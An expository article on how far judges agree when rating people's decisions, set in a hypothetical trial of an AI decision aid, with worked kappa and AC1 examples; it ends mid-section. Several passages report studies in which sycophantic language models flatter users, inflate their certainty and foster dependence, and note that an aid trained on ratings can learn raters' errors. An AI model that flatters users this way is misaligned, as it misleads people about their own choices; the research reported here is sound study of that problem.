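# Agreement among judges who rate whether a person's preference or decision is good

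## Why judges are asked to rate other people's decisions

Agreement among judges, or inter-rater agreement, is the degree to which different people give the same thing the same rating. Medical reports of large differences between people reading the same X-ray images go back to the 1940s, according to Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. People can also disagree when they rate how good somebody's decision is, or the preference behind it. This matters more now that people take personal decisions to AI systems. In the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice felt more comfortable asking it than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert in the subject. Developers of these systems need to know whether people decide better with them, and finding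 out often means asking other people to judge the decisions.

### A trial with a panel

Suppose that 200 people are each deciding whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent. A researcher picks half of them at random and gives them an AI aid, a system designed to help a person think a decision through without making it for them. The other half decide without it. Everyone then writes a page explaining what they decided and why. One participant, a payroll manager, writes that she will resign because her father has fallen twice this winter, her brother lives abroad, and her savings would last three years. A panel reads all 200 pages without knowing who had the aid, and rates each decision and its stated reasons from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). If the aided group scores higher, the aid appears to have helped.

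Medical researchers already run roughly similar trials. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had 228 American critical care physicians choose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician received AI advice on all but one case. Before recruitment began, five specialists with 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience had scored every treatment on offer, 14 to 16 per case, on a seven-point scale from most likely to harm the patient to most likely to help. They did not see the AI's output. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation picked a top-scored treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid. These percentages measure the quality of decisions only as well as the specialists'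 scores do, and Sivaraman and colleagues call those scores "imperfect proxies" for whether the patient survives.

The sepsis panel could score a short menu of treatments once, in advance, for everybody. A panel on family care could not do this, because the payroll manager's reasons are particular to her and somebody has to read them.

### Waiting for the outcome

Without judges, a researcher would have to wait to see how each decision turns out, which can take a lot of work. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) set up a website where people who were stuck on a decision could let a coin toss advise them. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them on whether to quit a job, and asked the participants two months and six months later how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

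Levitt needed the coin because people who make a big change differ from people who don't. Those who make one are younger, poorer and less likely to be married, and they surely differ in ways surveys don't record, so simply comparing the two groups' happiness cannot isolate the effect of the change. The coin randomly encouraged some people to make a change. By comparing people who got heads with people who got tails, and adjusting for how many followed the coin, Levitt could estimate the effect of the change itself. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, he found no statistically clear effect on happiness at two months and a large positive effect at six.

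A researcher who stopped at two months would therefore have missed the effect. Even six months is early to judge a decision to care for a parent, which may cost the carer years of pay and part of a pension. Participants also drop out over time. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. His estimate is also an average over people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, so it doesn't show whether any one of them chose well.

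Luck can also make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers, gives the example of poker, where the right play may have only a 51% chance of winning and so loses almost half the time. *I would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong* points out that a drunk who drives home has made a bad decision even if he arrives safely. The payroll manager's father could die a month after she resigns, or her old employer could go bankrupt and make the resignation look shrewd. Neither event would be much evidence of how well she decided.

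Judges can set luck aside only if they don't know how the decision turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic 1988 experiment with 692 lay judges. All of them read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of the people who have it. Some judges read that the operation went ahead and succeeded, others that it went ahead and failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of the decision was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the facts available to the decision-maker were the same. Ratings also differed by outcome among the 44 participants who had said that outcomes should not count (1.71 against 0.96). A smaller experiment, in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental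 Decision-Making Context*, found the same effect on all four of its dilemmas about parents' decisions, which are closer to the family case. So the panel in the job-and-parent trial should finish its ratings before anyone learns what happened to the 200 participants, or at least without being told.

### Asking the person

It would be easier to ask the payroll manager whether she is happy with her decision, and researchers often ask people this. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, which deals with people who decide whether a patient should join a study on the patient's behalf, notes that satisfaction is widely seen as a key part of a good decision, in a setting where the longer-term outcome may not be known immediately. But satisfaction also depends on luck. *Making a decision about trial participation* points out that people may be happier with their decision to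 enter a clinical trial if they got the treatment they were hoping for, or believe they did.

An AI aid can also change a person's satisfaction directly, which is a worse problem for a trial. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which is called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's responses 9% higher in quality. If the payroll manager's aid worked like that, she would report being very sure of her decision, and the researcher would count her certainty as a success.

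Other studies point the same way:

- Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an assistant under instructions to put accuracy first with the same model without those instructions. When a simulated user pushed back against its answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. Participants in the user studies found the accuracy-first version less satisfying.
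- Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at conversations with the chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.
- In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used a sycophantic model became less satisfied with their social interactions in real life.

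That last result is a problem for the running example. An aid that changes how a woman feels about time with her family could also change how she feels about caring for her father, and therefore how she answers any later question about the decision.

Her own view still counts for something, because she knows her father, her brother and her bank balance far better than a stranger who has read one page. A panel's advantage is narrower. Its members never talked to the aid, so it cannot have flattered them, though this protection is weaker if the aid helped her write the page.

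### Agreement, reliability and validity

A judge, or rater, is a person or model that rates someone else's preference, decision or reasoning. An item is the thing being rated, which here is one participant's decision and the reasons for it. People use three other terms loosely, but the differences between them matter for a panel's results.

Agreement is how often, or how closely, judges give the same item the same rating. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between items rather than between judges or occasions. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably although they are distinct. Suppose one judge scores four decisions 2, 3, 5 and 6, and another scores them 3, 4, 6 and 7. The two never give the same score, but they put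 the decisions in the same order, and their ratings distinguish good decisions from bad ones quite well. If both judges instead gave every decision a 5, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings would be useless for telling one decision from another.

Something close to the second situation turns up in practice. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two language models scored people's discussion messages for quality. On some criteria, among them respect for groups, the two models mostly gave identical scores while the reliability coefficient was fairly low, because nearly all the messages got the same score. (How to choose among the statistics is a subject of its own.)

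Ratings are valid if they measure what the researcher wants them to measure. Comparing judges with one another cannot establish this, because checking validity requires something outside the ratings. Geijer and colleagues note that studies of image quality often have no reference standard, and there is certainly none for the payroll manager.

Judges can agree strongly and still be wrong, as an example from outside decision research shows. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, but most people believe the opposite. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* uses this error to show that majorities can be wrong. A panel asked this question would show high agreement, and adding members would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

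Judges can also disagree often when a correct answer exists, as when people decide whether two photographs show the same stranger and the pair is hard. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, pooling several answers helped most on items that about 70% of responses got right. Two people who each have a 70% chance of being right, and who answer independently, will give the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% if they both guessed at random. Someone who saw only the agreement figure might conclude that the question had no correct answer, even though a large enough panel would usually get it right by majority vote.

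A map settles the first case, and the identities of the people photographed settle the second. Nobody can look up whether the payroll manager should resign. If a panel splits over it, we can't check whether the split is like the one over the photographs, and if the panel is unanimous, we can't check whether it is wrong in the way people are about Reno's location. This becomes a serious problem when a developer uses the ratings as an evaluation target, which is the score or label that an AI aid is tested against or trained to raise. An aid trained to raise a panel's ratings will learn whatever the panel rewards, including its mistakes.

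### Who sits on the panel

Researchers draw on three kinds of judge.

Practising experts, like the five intensive-care specialists in the sepsis trial, do related work for a living, so they should know consequences and options that an outsider would miss. Reading the payroll manager's page, a social worker might notice that she never considered unpaid leave, and a financial adviser might notice what three years without contributions would do to her pension. But no profession covers the whole decision, and expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated advice on management decisions, and the average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.158, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

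Trained raters are used for consistency. They apply written criteria that someone else drew up, so two raters reading the same page should look for the same things. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two people who knew the field applied written definitions to 30 pieces of feedback given to trainee surgeons. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.72 and 0.79 on criteria such as urgency and encouragement, though these figures are very uncertain with only 30 items. The drawback of relying on written criteria is that raters will probably overlook anything the criteria leave out.

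Lay panels consist of ordinary people, often recruited online, and are meant to bring in the range of values in the population. This matters for questions such as how much a daughter owes her father. Geijer and colleagues make a similar point about radiology, where raters of varied experience represent the general population of raters better than experts alone. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own choices, had 468 online workers assess 900 AI responses. Agreement between a worker and the average of the others was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and *HumanAgencyBench* states that such workers are "not a source of ground truth".

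It would be a mistake to rank the three kinds of judge by these numbers. The judges rated different material, and the statistics differ.

### Evidence from near cases

Very few studies have measured how far judges agree on whether a preference is itself a good one to have. This is partly because researchers have not settled what to measure. Hamilton, Lillie and colleagues (2016) reported in *What is a good medical decision?* that researchers and healthcare providers had no consensus on what defines a good decision or how to evaluate one. Another reason is probably that health researchers, who have long assessed decisions, tend to take the preference as given. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a definition under which a choice is good to the extent that it is informed and consistent with the patient's values. A judge using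 that definition checks whether the choice fits the values and has no reason to rate the values themselves.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from similar cases: treatment decisions, advice to managers, written reasoning and moral verdicts. Some resemble the payroll manager's case more than others. In the sepsis trial, the panel and the physicians shared the aim of keeping the patient alive. Moral verdicts are closer to a dispute about values. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. But those voters judge past conduct from one side's account, and the final verdict does not show how many of them dissented. Levitt had people outside his coin-toss experiment rate how much each decision matters in a life, so that he could sort the questions by importance. The average correlation between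 one person's ratings and another's was 0.707. That is high for untrained judges, but they were rating how much is at stake in a decision such as quitting a job, which people can agree on while disagreeing completely about whether to quit.

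## Deciding what the judges are to assess

The panel in the job-and-parent trial rates each decision, with its stated reasons, from 1 to 7. That sounds clear enough, but "is this a good decision?" can mean at least four things:

- The outcome question: did the decision turn out well? For the payroll manager, this means looking a year or two later at her father's health, her finances and how the two of them get on.
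- The reasoning question: did she think it through soundly? A judge would check whether she had looked into unpaid leave, priced a paid carer and considered how long her father might need help.
- The fit question: does the decision suit her own values? If she cares more about her family than about her career, resigning probably does.
- The worth question: is what she wants worth wanting? She may want to do all the caring herself, and a judge can ask whether that is a good thing to want.

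Suppose her page also says that she couldn't live with a stranger washing her father. Two judges, Anna and Martin, both think that resigning fits her values, since she has stated them plainly. Anna admires her devotion, while Martin thinks guilt is a bad reason to give up a career. If the form has a single box, Anna writes 6 and Martin writes 3, and the researcher can't tell why. If it has a box for each question, both write 6 for fit and differ only on worth. A single score can also hide a difference. A third judge, who has no objection to guilt, might write 3 as Martin did, but because the page never mentions unpaid leave.

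Judges who aren't told what to assess will decide for themselves. In the bypass experiment, Aiyer and colleagues told people only to evaluate the decision to go ahead with the operation. Afterwards they asked whether one should take the outcome into account in evaluating such decisions, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was 4.44 among people who had read about a success and 4.20 among those who had read about a failure. Some may have been justifying a rating they had already given, but most seem to have considered the outcome part of what they had to assess. A researcher interested in the reasoning behind the decision would therefore have collected ratings of something else.

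### Outcome and reasoning

To answer the outcome question, judges need to know what happened, over what period, and what would have happened otherwise. Nobody observes the last of these, so judges have to imagine it. A judge who watched a parent decline in a care home will imagine a bleaker alternative to resigning than a judge whose mother was happy in one.

Even so, judges can find it easier to agree on outcomes than on reasoning. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) provides the most direct comparison. Geriatricians and geriatric nurse practitioners reviewed the medical records of 313 frail older people at eight sites of a programme combining acute and long-term care. The researchers randomly assigned 180 of the records to two reviewers each (two geriatricians, two nurse practitioners, or one of each) and gave the other 133 to one reviewer each. Reviewers rated the process of care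 (what the staff did) and its outcomes (how the patient fared), both overall and for eight specific conditions, such as arthritis. The form set out what to rate, but the reviewers decided what counted as good.

Five of the outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, which the researchers called fair to good. None of the process measures did, which is poor but not unusual for medical reviewers. The researchers attributed the low reliability to three causes: reviewers could not distinguish well-managed cases from badly managed ones, individual reviewers had consistent biases, and physicians and nurse practitioners differed systematically from each other.

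Ratings are less reliable when most of them fall close together, as happened when two language models scored discussion messages. *Using structured implicit review to assess quality of care* (2000), a companion paper on the same programme, reports that reviewers rated the process of care good or very good in 70% of cases. A panel that reads 200 sensible-sounding pages may well have the same trouble telling cases apart.

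The companion paper also shows how much the wording of an outcome question matters. Reviewers judged that only 19% of patients had improved, but 28% had fared better than expected given their initial condition. Slow decline can be a success for a frail person, and the payroll manager's father might be weaker in a year but still doing far better than he would have alone. Judges therefore have to know which comparison to make.

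Luck remains a problem even when agreement is higher. The 1997 researchers recommended putting more emphasis on outcomes. This is reasonable for monitoring a whole programme, where luck mostly averages out, but it won't help anyone decide whether one woman chose well.

To assess her reasoning, judges need to know what she knew at the time, which options she considered and why she rejected the ones she did. A one-page account will leave some of this out. If it doesn't mention unpaid leave, one judge may assume she never thought of it and another that her employer refused it.

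Judges who know the outcome also use it to fill such gaps, and expertise doesn't prevent this. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

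Asking judges explicitly about reasoning doesn't fully prevent outcome bias either. In the original bypass experiment, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had people rate the quality of the thinking behind a decision, and the outcome still influenced their ratings.

Process ratings can still be useful when they are unreliable for single cases. In the companion paper, three of the eight sites consistently received poorer ratings than the other five. Judging a single case, such as the payroll manager's, requires more reliable individual ratings than comparing two groups of 100 people, as in the job-and-parent trial.

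### Fit with the person's own values

The fit question takes the person's standard as given, so the judges need to know that standard. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, a review of ways to measure whether care matches patients' goals, identifies four components: what the patient prefers, what treatment they had or intended to have, how well the treatment matches the preference, and how far they achieved the outcome they wanted. For the payroll manager, judges would need a statement of what matters to her, ideally written before she used the aid, and an account of what she decided. Whether she achieved what she wanted is a question about the outcome.

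When this information is available, judges can agree very closely on parts of the task. *Measuring goal-concordant care using electronic clinical notes* followed 109 seriously ill patients through their records. Reviewers classified the care the patients received, for example as aimed at extending life or at comfort, and the researchers then compared it with the goals in the notes. Pairs of reviewers gave the same classification 95% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92. But the researchers could not tell whether the care fitted the patient's goals in 126 of 398 periods of care (32%), because nobody had documented a discussion of goals or because the goals or the care were unclear.

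If the form forces an answer anyway, judges will guess what the person wanted, and we have good reason to distrust these guesses. In *Discordance between patient and provider* (2016), hospital patients, their nurses and their physicians each chose the patient's most important goal from a list. All three chose the same goal in only 20.2% of cases, and the kappa between patients and physicians was 0.09. Patients most often chose "be cured", while staff most often chose improving or maintaining health. The staff often disagreed with patients even though they were caring for them in person, and the trial's judges will have only a page to read.

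Telling judges clearly what the person values helps, but their own values can still influence their ratings. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) discuss an experiment about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in discrimination but feels a pull towards equality. People tended to say that the first Jim does not value discrimination but that the second Jim does value equality, although in both versions he wishes the pull would go away. Newman and colleagues suggest that people believe everyone has a good "true self" deep down, and so count whatever they themselves find good as part of a person's real values.

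Political views have a similar effect. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated earlier experiments, this time with 803 Americans, who read about people whose behaviour or views had changed. Liberals tended to see a change in a liberal direction as closer to the person's true self, and conservatives tended to see a change in a conservative direction that way.

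The payroll manager could easily be a case like this. If she writes that she believes in keeping her independence but feels drawn to her father's side, Anna may decide that the feeling reflects who the manager really is, and Martin may decide that the belief does, though both would think they were applying the manager's standard.

Judges may also know what a person wants and set it aside. In a survey experiment by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), Americans recommending treatment for fictional hospital patients were more likely to ignore a patient's wish for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia. So a panel can probably reach high agreement on fit when people state their values clearly and those values bear directly on the decision. When someone is torn, or judges think less of the person's judgment, agreement on fit may only mean that the judges share the same values.

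### Whether the preference is worth having

In a trial of an AI aid, judges who answer only the fit question can overlook a change the aid has made to a person's values. If a week with a chatbot persuades the payroll manager that careers are shallow, resigning will fit her new values. A record of her values from before that week would show the change, but not whether it was for the better. To assess that, the researcher needs some version of the worth question.

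A judge who answers this question replaces the payroll manager's standard with their own. Martin thinks guilt should not decide a career, but she may think that a daughter who felt no guilt would be a worse daughter. She is the one who will live with the decision, and a place on a panel gives Martin no authority over how she should live. The problem grows if a developer trains an aid on the ratings, because Martin's tastes would then influence the advice given to many thousands of users.

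Defenders of the question can reply that some preferences rest on mistakes that anyone could point out. Perhaps she wants to do all the caring because she believes her father would hate a paid carer, when he told her brother last month that he would prefer one. Or she wants to resign this spring but also wants a pension that requires two more years of service. Anna and Martin would both notice these mistakes, whatever they think about a daughter's duties. Once somebody told her, she would probably change her mind without any argument about values. A judge who points out such a mistake is still applying her standard, but with more accurate information.

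The reply works for these cases, but it defends only part of the worth question. It reduces that question to a search for errors, many of which a good answer to the reasoning question would already include. If she knows all the facts and still wants to wash her father herself, Martin can disagree only by appealing to his own values, and the objection still applies. Judges can also mistake a value for a fact. "She will regret losing her career" sounds like a prediction, but it may express little more than Martin's own love of work. A useful check is to have the judge state the mistake in a sentence, then ask a judge with opposite values whether it is a mistake.

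The nearest evidence on agreement about worth comes from moral dilemmas, and it suggests that agreement could be low. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three annotators judge 100 dilemmas, given a description of the consequences. Their kappa was 0.92 on whether a particular person in the story would benefit, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. On that second question, two annotators typically gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found a similar drop among annotators of material about the public "cancelling" of people, whose chance-corrected agreement was 0.501 on stance and 0.222 on acceptability.

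### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges sometimes agree more than this on moral verdicts. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short moral items, 100 from each of five domains, including everyday wrongdoing, duties and justice. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, such as whether an action was morally wrong or an excuse was reasonable. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.755. The items were short and clear by design and the annotators shared a broadly Central European background, which probably both raised agreement. The payroll manager's choice is more like the dilemmas with kappas in the 0.30s than like these items.

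When the annotators judged an everyday action wrong, they also gave reasons by ticking one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, gratitude and respect. They used the same list for some of the items about duties. Machidon and colleagues measured how far the annotators' reasons agreed using Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both annotators ticked divided by the number at least one of them ticked. If Anna ticks harm and gratitude and Martin ticks harm and promise-keeping, they share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.27 for duties.

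The verdict had two options and the list of principles had ten, so comparing agreement on verdicts with agreement on principles is not entirely fair. This weakens the case for concluding that people agree about what is wrong but disagree about why.

Judges match by chance less often when the list is longer. The kappa of 0.755 already corrects for chance, but the overlap figures don't. A rough correction is possible, because harm made up 41.3% of the principles that annotators chose for everyday wrongdoing and respect another 18.4%. If each annotator had picked one principle at random in the overall proportions, two annotators would have matched at least 22% of the time. Correcting for this turns the overlap of 0.42 into about 0.25 on a scale like kappa's. The gap is about as wide after the correction as before, so chance doesn't explain it.

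A longer list also produces disagreement between judges whose views don't conflict. Machidon and colleagues point out that a harmful action may also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust. Jaccard overlap therefore depends partly on how many boxes each judge tends to tick. If Anna ticks only harm and Martin ticks harm, respect and truthfulness, their overlap is 0.33, though neither has contradicted the other.

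Agreement was higher where annotators had to choose one reason from a shorter list. For duties, they classified the main point about each excuse in one of four ways, such as irrelevant or morally wrong, and two annotators matched 63.2% of the time. For justice, they had five options and matched 72.7% of the time. This last figure may overstate their agreement, because 89% of their choices were "deserved" or "not deserved", which nearly repeat the verdict. Annotators can still disagree when the list is short. In one excuse, a driver says he needn't pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse, but only two classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay.

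Other studies suggest that the kind of question matters as well as the number of options. In *MoCa* (2023), two annotators could assign any number of factors to stories about what caused an event, and their overlap, calculated in the same way, was 0.892. In *MFTCXplain* (2025), annotators labelled the moral content of Portuguese texts, and kappa was above 0.60 in each of the 11 categories. These annotators were mostly identifying what a text contained, whereas Machidon and colleagues' annotators had to say what made an act wrong. The dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs* show that judges can also disagree heavily over a simple choice between actions.

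The number of options therefore probably accounts for much but not all of the gap between 0.881 and 0.42. The rest matters for a panel because judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose Anna and Martin both say that a participant should keep his job, Anna because he promised his employer another year and Martin because resigning would ruin him financially. They will disagree about the next participant, who made the same promise but has plenty of money, and the researcher could not have predicted this from their first two verdicts.

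### Wording the question

For the job-and-parent trial, the researcher could replace the single box with four questions:

- "Using only what she could have known when she decided, how well did she consider her options and their consequences?"
- "Here is what she wrote before the study about what matters most to her. How well does the decision serve those things, whether or not you share them?"
- "Does what she wants depend on a factual error or a contradiction? If so, name it in one sentence."
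- "Leaving any mistakes aside, how good a thing is this to want, in your own opinion?"

The judges aren't asked about the outcome because they finish before anyone knows it, but a later survey can cover it. Splitting the worth question into a search for mistakes and a frank request for the judge's opinion keeps the objection about substituted values in view, since nobody can then present Martin's dislike of guilt as an error on her part. Researchers should report these two scores separately and not average all four, which would again reduce the assessment to a single rating. Credentialing Resource Center's *Use an effective rating system for case peer review* similarly advises hospitals to rate each aspect of a case in its own "pure" category. The rubric still needs written criteria for what "how well" means, including any that come from research on wisdom.

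Each question also needs a "can't tell" option, because otherwise a judge who lacks information will guess, and the guess will look like any other rating. Caplan and colleagues let their anesthesiologists answer that the care was impossible to judge, and *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* had a category for uncertain cases. If a third of the answers on fit are "can't tell", the researcher should collect better statements of values before recruiting more judges.

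The instructions should specify what judges should assume when information is missing. Machidon and colleagues told their annotators to judge each scenario as written, assume ordinary circumstances and add no facts of their own. The trial's panel needs a more specific rule, such as "if she doesn't mention an option, assume she didn't consider it". This will be unfair to participants who considered an option but didn't mention it, but it is better than letting each judge decide what to assume. Participants should also be told to list the options they rejected.

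If the researcher wants reasons as well as scores, judges can pick one main reason from a short list and then tick any others that apply. The single choice makes it fairer to compare agreement on reasons with agreement on the verdict, and the extra ticks record reasons that a single choice would leave out.

Before the real ratings begin, a few judges should try the form on perhaps ten pages and explain in their own words what they think each question means. If a judge says the fit question is about whether the person will be happy, the researcher should rewrite that question.

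## Measuring how far judges agree

After the judges fill in the form, the researcher measures their agreement, and the result depends heavily on which statistic the researcher uses. Suppose, as a simple case, that Anna and Martin read the same 100 decisions and mark each one good or bad. Each of them calls 90 good. They agree that 84 are good and 4 are bad. Of the 12 on which they differ, only Anna calls six good, and only Martin calls the other six good.

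### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the percentage of items to which the judges give the same rating. For Anna and Martin it is 88%. It is easy to understand and suits ratings in categories. It suits a seven-point scale less well, because it counts a 5 and a 6 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 7.

Judges can also match by luck. If Anna and Martin had each called 90% of the decisions good without reading them, they would both have said good on about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both said bad on about 1 (0.1 × 0.1). That is 82% agreement from judges who did no work. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the judges got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

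kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anna and Martin's kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa is for two judges who sort items into unordered categories. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, lists Fleiss' kappa and weighted kappa among the extensions of Cohen's kappa. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when judges choose nearby ratings on an ordered scale.

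### Case mix

Anna and Martin then rate a different 100 decisions, and each calls 50 of them good. They agree that 44 are good and 44 are bad, and again differ on 12. Agreement is still 88%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.76.

The judges differed exactly as often as before, and only the case mix (the proportion of good and bad decisions in the set) has changed. Kappas from studies with different case mixes therefore can't be compared directly, and a low kappa in a set of mostly good decisions doesn't prove that the judges were careless. The 200 sensible-sounding pages in the job-and-parent trial will probably be lopsided in this way. A researcher could raise kappa by picking an even mix of good and bad pages. This is a fair way to test judges, but the result would not describe how well they rate the actual participants.

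Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and some avoid it by using AC1, a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet. AC1 replaces the chance term in kappa's formula with 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the judges call good. In the lopsided set, the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.85. In the even set, AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa.

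Gwet's case for AC1 begins with an objection to kappa. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* points out that Cohen's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the two judges rate independently, so that one judge's answer gives no information about the other's. Judges who read the pages carefully don't rate independently. If 90% of the participants really did decide well, Anna and Martin deserve credit for saying so, but kappa treats most of their agreement as chance.

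AC1 assumes that judges are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest. Nobody can observe which items are guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from the split between good and bad ratings, treating an even split as a sign of guessing. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, illustrate the consequences with an example in which two judges each call 90% of items good but never agree on a bad one. The table adds this example, along with judges who rate at random, to the two sets above.

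| 100 decisions | Both good | Both bad | Differ | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge calls 90 good | 84 | 4 | 12 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Each judge calls 50 good | 44 | 44 | 12 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Each calls 90 good at random | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Each calls 90 good, never the same bad one | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Judges who haven't read the pages get an AC1 of 0.78, which is higher than the 0.76 that careful judges get on the even set. This seems a decisive reason not to rely on AC1 alone, at least when the panel is meant to distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Gwet is right that kappa's chance term doesn't describe what careful judges do, but the term still gives a useful comparison because it estimates how often two judges with the same habits would agree if they learned nothing from the page. The choice between kappa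 and AC1 hardly matters when the case mix is nearly even. In Gwet's worked example, where one rater puts 55 of 100 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 there, kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

It also helps to calculate agreement separately for each verdict, because this shows where agreement is low more clearly than any single coefficient. Anna and Martin made 20 "bad" calls between them, and 8 of these were on items that both called bad, so agreement on "bad" is 40%. Agreement on "good" is 168 out of 180, or 93%.

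### Scientists rating peer reviews

The same thing happens with real experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first marked whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones on three levels, and marked whether those that were at least marginally significant had enough evidence. They rated papers in their own fields but had no training or calibration session. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same 908 criticisms.

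Two scientists gave the same answer 84.7% of the time when judging whether the human reviewers' criticisms were correct. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81. Most verdicts were "correct", so the expected chance agreement was about 83%. Kim and colleagues treat the low kappa despite high agreement as a case of the kappa paradox and use AC1 as their main measure.

But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which criticisms were wrong. The published figures imply that both scientists called a human criticism wrong in about 11 cases, and that only one of them did in about 87. When one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 20% of the time. An editor could rely on these ratings to judge whether most of the criticisms were sound, but would learn very little from one scientist's verdict about which ones were unsound.

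For the AI reviewers' criticisms, agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.6%, and so was AC1, at 0.84, but kappa was much higher, at 0.47. A slightly more even case mix explains only part of the rise in kappa. By the same arithmetic, both scientists called about 25 AI criticisms wrong and only one scientist called about 42 others wrong, so agreement on "wrong" was about 54%. The scientists agreed much more on which criticisms were wrong when an AI had written them, a difference that percent agreement and AC1 barely reflect. They may have agreed more because the AI reviewers had to quote evidence for every claim.

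The choice of coefficient changes which question appears to have the least agreement. Over all 908 criticisms, AC1 was 0.82 for correctness, 0.44 for significance and 0.86 for evidence, so agreement appears by far the lowest on significance. Kappa was 0.28, 0.31 and 0.12, so by that measure agreement was highest on significance and lowest on evidence. The scientists gave the same significance rating only 59.9% of the time, so Kim and colleagues are probably right to call significance the most subjective of the three, though a question with three options also gives judges more ways to differ.

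### Ratings on a scale

The trial's panel gives scores from 1 to 7, so the researcher needs a measure that takes account of how far apart two scores are. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, does this by comparing disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

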